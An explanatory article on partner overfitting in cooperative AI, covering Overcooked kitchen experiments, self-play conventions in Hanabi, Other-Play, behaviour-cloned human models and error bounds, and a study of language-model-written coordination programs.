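# Overfitting to simulated human partners when training cooperative and assistive agents

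## Why agents are trained with simulated people, and how that goes wrong

Agents that work with people usually train with a simulated partner, a program that takes the person's place. An agent can come to rely on things the program does and people don't, so that it performs well in simulation but badly with a person. This failure is called partner overfitting. It occurs wherever a machine has to fit its actions to a person's, including in robots that take objects from someone's hand, computer-controlled teammates in games, systems that share control of a craft with its pilot, and chat assistants.

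The term "overfitting" comes from statistics, where a model overfits if it captures accidents of its training data along with the underlying pattern. Strouse, McKee and colleagues applied it to cooperation in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, writing that standard training methods produce agents that "overfit to their training partners". The analogy is loose in one respect, because more data of the same sort usually reduces statistical overfitting, whereas a million extra rounds with the same program only make an agent better at working with that program.

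### The cost of practising with people

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent follows a policy, a rule that takes what the agent currently observes and gives its next action (or a probability for each possible action). The environment returns a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a round. The method needs no examples of good behaviour, but it takes an enormous number of attempts because the early policy is close to random and rarely earns a reward.

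In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to cook with a partner in five small video-game kitchens. They report that one of their methods used 5 to 11 million steps of play per agent, depending on the kitchen, but they had about 18,000 steps per kitchen from pairs of human players.

Training one agent for each of the five kitchens takes 38 million steps. If people had to supply that practice, it would take them roughly 2,100 hours at a brisk five moves a second. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) paid participants an average of $19.46 an hour in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. At that wage, a single training run would cost about $41,000, and researchers normally repeat a run several times from different random starting points. The simulator that Zhang and colleagues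 use runs 4,096 kitchens in parallel on one graphics processor and produces around 30,000 frames a second, so 38 million steps take about 21 minutes.

Training with real people has problems besides cost. A person would spend the first few hundred hours with an agent that acts at random, and a robot learning to take objects from a human hand would drop many of them first. People also change as they play, so a person's behavior at the end of training would differ from their behavior at the start.

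*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) explains that live human feedback and large behavioural datasets are often too expensive, while purely simulated training overfits to conventions, which are arbitrary ways of coordinating that work only if both players follow them. Its test case shows that even a small difference between simulated and human partners can matter. Two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. An ordinary simulated partner registers any change in the craft's motion at once, and the game advances a frame every 20 milliseconds. Simmons and colleagues put the human delay between seeing and acting at 140 to 190 milliseconds, or seven to nine and a half frames. An agent that times its engine burns to a partner who straightens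 the craft within a frame or two will mistime them with any human, however skilled. The researchers therefore build human reaction delays into their simulated partners.

### One reward for two players

Researchers usually describe cooperation as a common-payoff game, which *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) defines as a game in which all agents have the same payoff. If $\pi_A$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_H$ is the person's, then $J(\pi_A, \pi_H)$ is the total reward the pair can expect. Because they share this reward, neither can gain at the other's expense, but either can lower it for both.

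An assistance game is a common-payoff game in which only the human knows what the reward depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes this with reward parameters $\theta$ that the human observes and the agent does not, though both know the prior probability of each value of $\theta$. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) builds such a game in a Minecraft-like world, where $\theta$ is the plan of a house that the human can see and the assistant cannot. Because both receive the same reward, the human benefits from acting in ways that reveal the plan, and the assistant benefits from inferring it from what the human does. This makes the human harder to simulate, because the simulation has to reproduce how people's actions depend on what they want as well as the actions themselves.

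Now hold the partner's policy fixed. The policy that scores highest with that partner is the best response to it:

$$\pi_A^* = \arg\max_{\pi_A} J(\pi_A, \pi_H)$$

Once the partner is frozen, only one learner remains, and the partner's behaviour becomes part of the environment. Carroll and colleagues, for example, embed a model of human play in the game and treat its choices as part of the game's dynamics. Ordinary single-agent algorithms then apply, but they treat the partner's habits and the game's rules alike. "The partner reaches out whenever the agent stops at the counter" and "soup takes 20 steps to cook" are both regularities the agent can use to raise its score, and nothing in the training signal marks the first as an artefact of the simulated partner.

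In self-play, the agent's simulated partners are copies of itself, so the algorithm looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximizes $J(\pi, \pi)$. This needs no human data. A human model is a simulated partner meant to predict what people do. It can be learned from recordings of human behaviour or built from an assumption, such as that people choose roughly the best action for their goal. For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version in which a language model is prompted with a task and writes the messages of a user who wants that task done.

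### Why a partner's mistakes matter more in cooperation

Self-play has produced programs that beat or rivalled human experts at Go, StarCraft and Dota without playing any humans in training. Agents trained this way can still have trouble with unfamiliar partners, and Carroll and colleagues argue that competition hides this difficulty. They illustrate the argument with two small game trees, in which the AI player moves left or right and then the human moves left or right.

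The first tree is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. The AI player plans for the human's best reply and goes right, where that reply (left) still leaves it with 3. The human mistakenly goes right instead, and the AI player gets 7. In the second tree, the players share the payoff. The AI player goes left, expecting the human to go right, which would give both players 8. The human goes left instead, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

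A little notation shows that this does not depend on the numbers. Let $u(a, b)$ be the AI player's payoff when it makes move $a$ and the other player replies with $b$. The two plans aim at

$$v = \max_a \min_b u(a,b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad w = \max_a \max_b u(a,b)$$

The zero-sum plan picks the move with the best worst case, so the AI player gets at least $v$ whatever the reply. The cooperative plan picks the move with the best possible outcome, $w$, but doesn't guarantee how close the pair will get to it.

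In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent is guaranteed a minimum result only if it plays exactly optimally against a worst-case opponent, and a trained program only approximates such play. In some cooperative games, an agent also loses little by misjudging its partner, for example when it can do most of the job alone. Teams of humans and AI players did well at Dota and a Capture the Flag game, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that their advantage may have come from the AI players' individual ability, so these results may not show that self-play carries over to cooperation.

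Some of the human's apparent mistakes are reasonable actions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and rely on limited hints from each other. Agents that trained together came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play. A person who takes "red" to mean red has done nothing wrong, but the agent's plan depended on a response that only its training partner would give.

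### A worked example: handing over a plate

An agent in a kitchen has to get a full plate to the other side. It can hold the plate out over the counter, which earns a reward of 10 if its partner takes it and 0 if not. Or it can carry the plate around itself, which is slower but always earns 6. In training, the simulated partner takes the plate 95% of the time. Real people, who may be busy or looking elsewhere, take it 40% of the time.

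With the simulated partner, a handover earns 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points on average, compared with 6 for carrying the plate. The learning algorithm is not given the 95% figure. It tries both actions, collects about 9,500 points from a thousand handovers and 6,000 from a thousand solo trips, and shifts the policy towards the handover until the agent hardly ever carries a plate. With people, the same policy earns an average of 0.40 × 10 = 4 points per plate.

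The score fell by 5.5, from 9.5 to 4, but partner overfitting accounts for only part of that. Even a policy trained on these people could score at most 6 per plate, by always carrying. The agent therefore lost 3.5 points because people are less dependable at this counter than the program was, and no training could have recovered them. It lost the other 2 because it had learned the wrong habit. Comparing only the simulated and real scores would wrongly attribute the whole fall to the agent.

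Handing over the plate is better than carrying it when the chance $p$ that the partner takes it satisfies $10p > 6$, that is, when $p$ is above 60%. A simulated partner therefore affects the agent's choice only through which side of 60% its acceptance rate falls on. Suppose real people accept the plate 40% of the time, while one human model accepts it 65% of the time and another accepts it 5% of the time. The first model is closer to the truth (25 points off, against 35), but it produces an agent that hands plates over and earns 4 on average. The second produces an agent that carries them and earns 6. A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well an agent trained with it will do, at least when the decision is near a threshold.

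Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If the simulated partner had taken the plate 40% of the time and real people 95%, the agent would have learned to carry the plate itself. It would have scored 6 both in the simulator and with people, even though it could have scored 3.5 points more per plate with people.

The 40% is an average, and the agent's best strategy depends on how people differ. Suppose four people in ten always take the plate and six in ten never do. One trial offer loses 2 points in expectation (4 instead of 6), but afterwards the agent knows which sort of person it has. It can then earn an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 per plate, 1.6 more than by always carrying, which makes up for the loss by the second plate after the trial. Training with the 95% partner gives an agent no reason to learn to make a trial offer, because that partner's response to one offer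 doesn't help predict its response to the next.

Self-play almost automatically produces a simulated partner that takes the plate 95% of the time. The partner is a copy of the agent, collects the same reward, and has no better action available than taking the plate, so training pushes its rate towards 100%. The few remaining refusals are random actions that the algorithm uses for exploration. Training for real handovers has the same structure. *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026) describes a robot that learns, in a physics simulation, to receive a parcel from a simulated partner who shares its reward, so any delay in completing the task lowers the partner's reward too. A person with a parcel is under no such pressure. The training method therefore places hidden rules, such as a delay before the partner starts, between what the partner's policy chooses and what its hand does. The robot never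 observes these rules.

The agent in the plate example can hand over and carry plates, and it has the right goal of getting a plate to the other side. The only flaw in its policy is a wrong assumption about the partner. This differs from goal misgeneralization, where an agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach.

### The Overcooked kitchens

Much of the evidence on partner overfitting comes from one test environment, a simplified version of the cooperative cooking video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019. The only objects are onions, dishes and soups. Two cooks move on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, put the soup in a dish and take it to the serving area. Each soup gives both players 20 points, so a pair that delivers ten in a round, typically 400 steps, scores 200. At each step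 a player can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on the tile in front.

Under these rules, partners can easily make conflicting plans. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The fastest plan in this layout is for the human to turn round and fetch the onion while the agent serves the soup, but most people in the human's position would pick up a dish. An agent whose policy fits an optimal partner heads for the dishes too, so the pair loses time over one soup while the other pot still lacks an onion.

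The environment has five standard kitchens. The summary below combines the original descriptions with those in *MARS-RA* (2026) and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which both still test on all five.

| Kitchen | Plan | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room with a single pot and a single serving point | Staying out of each other's way while keeping the pot in use |
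| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate work areas; one has onions close by, the other has the serving point close by | Each player taking the job that is quick from their side |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow circular corridor with ingredients and pots in opposite corners | Moving in compatible directions and using both pots |
| Forced Coordination | A counter separates the players; onions and dishes on one side, pots and serving on the other | Passing everything across, since neither player can serve a dish alone |
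| Counter Circuit | A larger ring with onions, dishes, pots and serving on four different sides | Passing onions over the central counter, which few players think of at once |

In Counter Circuit, the layout closest to the plate example, an agent can leave an onion on the counter, which helps only if the partner picks it up, or carry it around the ring itself. Forced Coordination removes the safe option of carrying it, so the pair scores nothing if the partner ignores what the agent puts on the counter.

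Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that have used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first. Almost all of them change only the partner and test the agent in the kitchen where it trained, so the agent can have memorized the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues used the same design when they originally found that self-play agents do far worse with a model of human play than with copies of themselves. Later versions of the environment, such as *OvercookedV2* (2025), keep the five kitchens and add new recipes and restricted views. The original game has no hidden goal, since both cooks know from the start that onion soup scores. Researchers who study assistance games have therefore had to build other environments, such as Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game.

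## Training an agent with copies of itself

Self-play starts from a neural network with random weights. That one network controls both players, and each copy sees the game from its own position and chooses its own actions. After each batch of rounds, the learning algorithm makes actions that earned more reward than usual more likely, and the updated network plays the next batch with itself. Two cooks acting at random almost never finish a soup, so Carroll and colleagues gave their agents small extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and phased these out during training.

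When a game offers several equally good ways to coordinate, this loop picks one by accident. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever. Both get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. If the network pulls lever $i$ with probability $p_i$, two copies of it earn on average

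$$J = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Networks usually compute a preference score $z_i$ for each action and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. The slope of $J$ with respect to one score is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = 2p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

Training therefore raises the probability of any lever whose probability is above $\sum_j p_j^2$ and lowers the others. Suppose the random starting weights give one lever a probability of 10.9% and the other nine 9.9% each. The cutoff is just over 10%, so the first lever gains with every update until the network always pulls it and gets the maximum score of 1. Another run starts from different random weights and usually ends on a different lever, so two agents from separate runs pick the same lever about one time in ten.

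Pairing agents from separate runs is the most common form of cross-play. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the self-play–cross-play gap as agents' average score with their own training partners minus their average score with agents from other runs. A large gap means the agents rely on arbitrary conventions. In the lever game, the gap is about 0.9 out of a possible 1. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe robots that swerve to avoid each other. Each self-play run settles on left or right at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

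### Colour codes in Hanabi

The Hanabi agents that used "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe had learned such a convention. A hint in Hanabi points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number and uses up one of a limited supply of tokens. The literal content of a hint is often not enough to act on. For example, a player who knows that a card is blue still doesn't know whether it is the blue card the team needs next.

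Self-play can also settle on a code, much as it settles on a lever. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the Hanabi hint "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. Early in training, a blue hint happens to come before a successful play of the leftmost card, and the algorithm makes both moves a little more likely. Giving the hint then raises the expected score more because the partner is more likely to respond, and so does responding because the hint is more reliable. The rules of Hanabi treat all five colours alike, so a code that uses every colour has 120 equally good versions (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and chance events early in training decide which one a run learns.

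Hu and colleagues measured the loss in score for agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own training partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one such pair, an agent hinted a colour to make its partner discard its first card, but the partner had learned to respond to that hint by playing its second card.

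Agents trained in separate self-play runs can miscoordinate even without neural networks. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 self-play runs on a miniature Hanabi with counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm from game theory. Agents from runs that had reached different conventions miscoordinated when paired.

### Why a population of agents grows alike

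Practising with several partners might make an agent more flexible, and population-based training is an attempt at this. Carroll and colleagues kept three agents, each with its own network. In each cycle they trained every pairing, holding one agent fixed while the other learned, and recorded the scores. They then replaced the worst agent with a copy of a better one and slightly changed the copy's training settings, such as the learning rate.

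Suppose two of the agents in the lever game have settled on lever 3 and the third on lever 7. The first two score 1 with each other, while the third scores 0 with everyone, so the procedure replaces it with an agent that pulls lever 3. Mutating the learning rate does not bring lever 7 back. The procedure selects for agreement with the rest of the population, so an agent with a different but equally good convention scores the same as a bad agent.

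Joint training has this effect even if no agent is deleted. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four Hanabi agents, pairing the members of each population at random and updating every agent separately. Agents scored about 23.5 on average with members of their own population and about 20 with members of the other. The two populations used colour hints in very different ways, but the score held up because they seldom gave them. Hu and colleagues judged both populations hard for a person to play with. Fictitious co-play avoids the problem by training the pool members separately and freezing them before the final agent trains with them.

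### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested whether agents trained with these methods can work with people, and most later work on partner overfitting builds on their design. They first recorded pairs of people playing together, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They removed games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long.

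The researchers randomly divided each kitchen's games into two groups and trained a human model on each by behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to imitate recorded actions. One model was available for training agents, and the other was kept out of training to serve as a human proxy, which stands in for people in tests. They trained five versions of each model and deliberately chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training model, because real people would probably play better than a model that imitates them.

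| Agent | Partner it trains or plans with |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself |
| Population-based | Two other agents that are learning at the same time |
| Joint planner | A second player who follows the same near-optimal plan |
| Imitator | None; it is the training model itself, used as an agent |
| Best response to the training model | The training model, by reinforcement learning |
| Planner with the training model | The training model, with its random choices removed |
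| "Gold standard" | The human proxy, which is also the test partner |

The "gold standard" agent shows roughly how much a learner can earn with the proxy if it trains with the right partner. A self-play pair scores more than any pair that includes the proxy, partly because the proxy is a weaker cook. As in the plate example, an agent's shortfall from the gold standard measures what it loses through its own training, while its shortfall from the self-play score also includes the loss from having a weaker partner.

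In most kitchens, an agent trained with the human model from the start never learned to cook properly and relied on the model to earn the reward. Carroll and colleagues therefore started training the best-response agent in self-play, then gradually replaced its copies with the human model.

Each agent then played with the proxy. The self-play and population-based agents did very well with partners trained the same way, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the imitator. The best response to the training model did better than both and came closer to the gold standard. The test somewhat favours this agent, because its training partner and the proxy were built by the same method from games by the same pool of people.

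The planners ran in only two kitchens because they required so much computation. The joint planner works out the best plan for both players, takes one step, looks at what the partner did and plans again. Although it has learned no habits, it too did far worse with the proxy than with itself, largely because it relied on its partner moving optimally and the proxy was much slower. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did well, but one with the training model often got stuck in loops with the proxy for the rest of the round, because every player in these runs chose its moves without randomness.

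### The same agents with real people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, again on Mechanical Turk, and assigned each to one of three agents: self-play, population-based or the best response to the training model. Each person played all five kitchens with the same agent. This between-subjects design prevented participants from comparing agents or carrying habits from one agent to another.

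The best response earned more than the self-play and population-based training agents in three kitchens, and about as much as the better of them in the other two kitchens. An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance, found a significant effect of agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the best response earned more than self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). In some kitchens, people did better with the best response than pairs of people did together.

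These figures leave out 41 games. Some were incomplete or had a player who did nothing. In others, participants knew they were playing with an AI and deliberately got in its way to see what it would do. When the uncooperative games are included, the effect shrinks to F(2,250) = 4.10 and the p-value for the advantage over self-play is just above the usual .05 threshold (p = .06). Excluding these games is reasonable if the question is how well an agent cooperates with someone who is trying to cook. But the evidence that the agent does better than self-play with human partners is weaker than the main test suggests.

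The gain was also smaller with people than in simulation, which Carroll and colleagues attribute mainly to people adapting. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-based agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when a person stood in the way. People learned this and kept clear, which the proxy could not do. Adaptation helps most with an agent that has rigid habits, so it narrows the gap between the agents. The best-response agent can't exploit people's adaptation because the model it trained with never adapts.

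They also point to differences between kitchens. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the training model imitated people poorly, so the agent had learned to fit the wrong partner. In one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, reinforcement learning went badly and the agent left most of the work to its partner. Carroll and colleagues also improved their training settings after the user study and updated the simulation results, but did not repeat the study, so some of the difference between the simulation and study results may come from comparing newer agents with older ones.

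The observed failures seem to come from conventions that the human partners didn't know. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. The agent therefore stood waiting for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-play and population-based agents kept to one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the task. When a person came the other way, the two collided repeatedly until the person gave way. The best-response agent used both pots and could lead or follow in the ring. It pushed ahead on the short route when it had a plate to fill with soup, but usually followed the person's choice of route when it carried onions.

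Carroll and colleagues call these observations speculative, but one of their measurements fits them. When they checked how well each model predicted people's moves in the user study, the self-play and population-based agents did poorly, while both cloned models did reasonably well.

The best response may have done better because its training partner was erratic rather than because it resembled a person. A cloned model acts more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with it exposes the agent to a wider range of situations. Any sufficiently noisy partner might have helped as much. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because population-based training should also widen the range, and a planner can handle any situation, yet both failed.

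The argument from population training is weak if training the agents together makes them alike. The argument from planners is stronger, though it rests on tests in only two kitchens. The experiments did not include an agent trained with a partner as noisy as the human model but no more humanlike than a copy of the agent. The paper also concedes that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

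### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues attacked arbitrary conventions without using any human data. Their method, Other-Play, relies on the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping blue with green throughout a game of Hanabi is one. If $\phi$ is a symmetry picked at random, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the policies of the two players, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's policy after relabelling, Other-Play maximizes

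$$J_{OP} = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

The training program shuffles the colours separately for each agent at the start of every round, so a card that one agent sees as blue may look green to its partner. A code in which "blue" means "play the leftmost card" then fails during training, and the algorithm drops it.

This is equivalent to practising with a stranger who has chosen labels independently. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes the score, so the score equals $J(\psi(\pi^1), \psi\phi(\pi^2))$ for a second random symmetry $\psi$. Since $\phi$ is random, $\psi\phi$ is a random symmetry independent of $\psi$, and the average is therefore the score of two players who have each chosen a labelling at random.

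If one of the ten levers pays 0.9 instead of 1, self-play still converges on a 1-point lever, and agents from separate runs match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Other-Play treats the nine 1-point levers as interchangeable, so always pulling one of them earns only 0.11 during training. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can single out from the rules, so Other-Play agents pull it and earn 0.9 with new partners as well as their training partner.

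For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random starts. They also tried an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
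| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' scores with their own partners barely differ, so nobody could have found the problem from those scores. Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone, apparently because it pushes agents to act on what the hints literally reveal.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent from the bottom row of the table and one with a published self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on 3 and the same on 2 (p = 0.004). Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85%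 with the self-play agent. They kept their points when this happened, although the usual rule gives zero.

The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 when paired with agents from other runs that differed only in their random start. That was almost as good as an Other-Play agent's score, but the self-play agent did much worse with people. A high cross-play score may be necessary for working with people, as Hu and colleagues argue, but it evidently isn't enough.

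Wolski and colleagues tested whether cross-play between runs of the same code overstates how well separate teams' agents would cooperate. They trained 22 variants of Other-Play on the cooperative game Yokai, changing details such as network type and learning-rate schedule. Half the variants played too poorly to use. Agents from the other 11 scored 4.89 with other runs of the same variant and 4.85 with different variants, which is not a meaningful difference. This suggests that code details have little effect on cooperation between competent agents in this game, but the test covered only one training method.

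Other-Play also requires someone to list the symmetries beforehand. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes agents that discover relabellings themselves by searching for ones that preserve the score of strong self-play policies. Agents trained with 11 of these relabellings cooperated well with agents from other training runs, although Hanabi has 120 colour symmetries.

A harder problem is that several incompatible policies can be equally good under Other-Play. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not break this code, and another agent may attach a different meaning to the same hint. Hu and colleagues had argued that Other-Play is the best method two players could agree on, but Treutlein and colleagues showed that their proof depends on there being a single best policy. They suggested that this flaw may explain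 the gap of about 8 points that remains when Hanabi agents train with Other-Play alone. They also proved that adding a shared rule for breaking ties makes the method optimal. But an arbitrary tie-break that everyone must know in advance is itself a convention, so they concluded that the mathematical problem needed restating.

Other-Play has further limits with human partners. It removes only conventions that an exact symmetry makes interchangeable. If one pot in a kitchen is a step closer to the onions than the other, swapping the pots changes the game, so the agent can still learn to use only the top pot. The method also doesn't teach the agent how slowly people move, which is what made the joint planner fail. And it deliberately ignores labels, which people often use to coordinate. For example, two friends who need to meet in New York without arranging a place can rely on which places are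 famous.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can produce the same gap without any training on the game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave five models a written description of a cooperative game and asked each to write a program that plays both sides. They told each model that its program would have to play with independently written ones and that it should aim for a high score in that test.

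In one of the games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can lose 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Using the light scores 10 if both programs give it the same meaning and −10 if they give it opposite meanings, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

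| Model that wrote the program | Program with itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Each same-model figure comes from only three pairs of programs, so the differences between individual models mean little. The average score with other models' programs is far below the 5 points that any pair could have guaranteed itself.

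Many of the programs derive their code from alphabetical order, which makes the first signal stand for the cat. Some put "on" before "off", while others treat off and on as 0 and 1, which puts "off" first and gives the opposite code. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German dog (*Hund*) comes before cat (*Katze*).

Labels can also help agents coordinate. In a small card game with two equally good codes, programs written by different models scored 9.53 out of 10 together because nearly all of them matched the first letter with the first number. A method that ignores labels would have to choose the safe option, which scores 8. The gap between self-play and cross-play appeared in most of the nine games, but not all.

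Hayler and colleagues also tested models newer than those in the table, which date from late 2025, and had them choose each move directly instead of writing a program. As Alice, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its lowest reasoning setting and removed it 74% of the time at its highest. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it 6% to 11% of the time, much less than the older GPT-5.2. Stronger models are therefore not reliably better at noticing that no shared code exists.

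Adding an instruction to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace raised the average score in the cat-and-dog game from −0.51 to 4.46 when programs from different models played together. The instruction closed the gap in only one other game. It also made models too cautious in a ten-round version of the cat-and-dog game, where partners have time to establish a code as they play. Playing both sides move by move, GPT-5.2 averaged about 83 points without the instruction, but with it took the safe option in every round and scored exactly 50.

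## Training an agent against a model learned from human data

Recordings of people contain information that Other-Play can't give an agent, such as how slowly people move. The usual way to use these recordings is to clone the people's behaviour, freeze the clone, and train the agent by reinforcement learning with the clone as the second player.

Carroll and colleagues trained their best-response agent this way. They split each recorded game into two lists, one per player, pairing each situation with the action the player took. This gave about 36,000 examples per kitchen, half for the training model and half for the test proxy. They then trained a small neural network to predict the action from the situation.

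If the recordings contain $N$ situations $s_i$ in which people took actions $a_i$, the clone $\hat\pi_H$ minimizes the cross-entropy loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat\pi_H(a_i \mid s_i)$$

which is low when the clone gives high probability to what people did. Because they had so little data, Carroll and colleagues described each situation to the network with 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. The clones still got stuck sometimes, for instance by walking into each other over and over. The researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position.

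### Errors that look like help

The clone is trained only on situations that occurred in the recordings. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor usually get past each other quickly, so the recordings probably contain few examples of cooks blocking each other for ten seconds. But a half-trained agent blocks its partner constantly, and the clone's actions in these situations depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

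Training makes this worse because it does not pick unfamiliar situations at random. For any agent policy $\pi_A$, the simulated score is the real score plus an error:

$$J(\pi_A, \hat\pi_H) = J(\pi_A, \pi_H) + \Delta(\pi_A)$$

The algorithm increases the left side but cannot separate the two terms on the right, so a policy can score highest because it works well with people or because the clone inflates its score.

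In the earlier example, the agent with a plate earns 10 if its partner accepts the plate and 6 if it carries the plate round. Suppose the counter has ten spots where no recorded pair ever left a plate. People would take a plate from any of them 40% of the time, while the clone's rates there are guesses spread evenly between 0% and 80%, so they are right on average. A handover looks worthwhile if the clone's rate is above 60%, and each spot has a one-in-four chance of that. But the agent tries all ten, so there is a 94% chance that at least one looks worthwhile. The clone's rate at the best spot is 73% on average, so the agent scores about 7.3 per plate in simulation and 4 with people. Longer training doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more likely to find that spot.

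*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how an agent trained with a clone of human players can fail in Hanabi. If the agent invents a convention during training, the human data doesn't determine how the clone should react, and the agent can build a strategy on whatever the clone does. Human partners may then find the agent's moves senseless and stop playing normally, or quit.

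The clone learned from about 235,000 online games and averaged 19.72 points out of 25 when playing with itself. The best response to it averaged 23.19 with the clone but 21.21 with expert human players, even though the experts are much stronger than the clone. Some of this drop may instead come from unfamiliar conventions, because experts tend to play on websites other than the one that supplied the data.

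### How far apart the simulated and real scores can be

Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that in every situation the clone's action probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the person's in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If this distance is at most 0.01, we can pair the clone's choices with the person's so that they differ at most one time in a hundred.

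Now imagine two games side by side, with the same agent and the same luck, one with the person and one with the clone. While both games are in the same situation, they split at the next step with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that they have split by step $t$ is therefore at most $t\varepsilon$, and it can't exceed 1. Until the split the games earn identical rewards, and after it the rewards differ by at most 1 per step. Over a task of $T$ steps,

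$$\big|J(\pi_A, \hat\pi_H) - J(\pi_A, \pi_H)\big| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min(1,\, t\varepsilon)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the scores differ by at most 2.1 of a possible 20 points over 20 steps. Over 400 steps, the length of a typical Overcooked round, the limit is 350.5 of 400 points, which is almost no guarantee. The first 100 steps contribute 50.5 points of this, and the other 300 contribute a full point each. With a clone ten times as accurate, the limit would still be 80 points.

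Using the exact probability of a split, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, instead of $t\varepsilon$ lowers the bound from 350.5 to about 303. Lowering it further requires more assumptions about the task. For example, a task might give 1 point per step until the partner drops something and nothing after that. The agent then scores 400 with a clone that never drops anything, but only about 97 on average with a person who drops something on 1% of steps. In most tasks, a drop does less harm. If it loses only that step's point, the agent scores 396 on average with the person.

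When paired with the person, the best response to the clone can score below the best agent for the person by up to twice the bound, because scores measured with the clone may be too high for the first agent and too low for the second. Over 20 steps, this difference can reach 4.2 points.

Behaviour cloning does not guarantee the assumed error of at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation. It reduces the average error over situations that people reached with each other, but the bound requires a small error in the situations that the agent brings about. In situations with no recordings, the error can be as high as 1.

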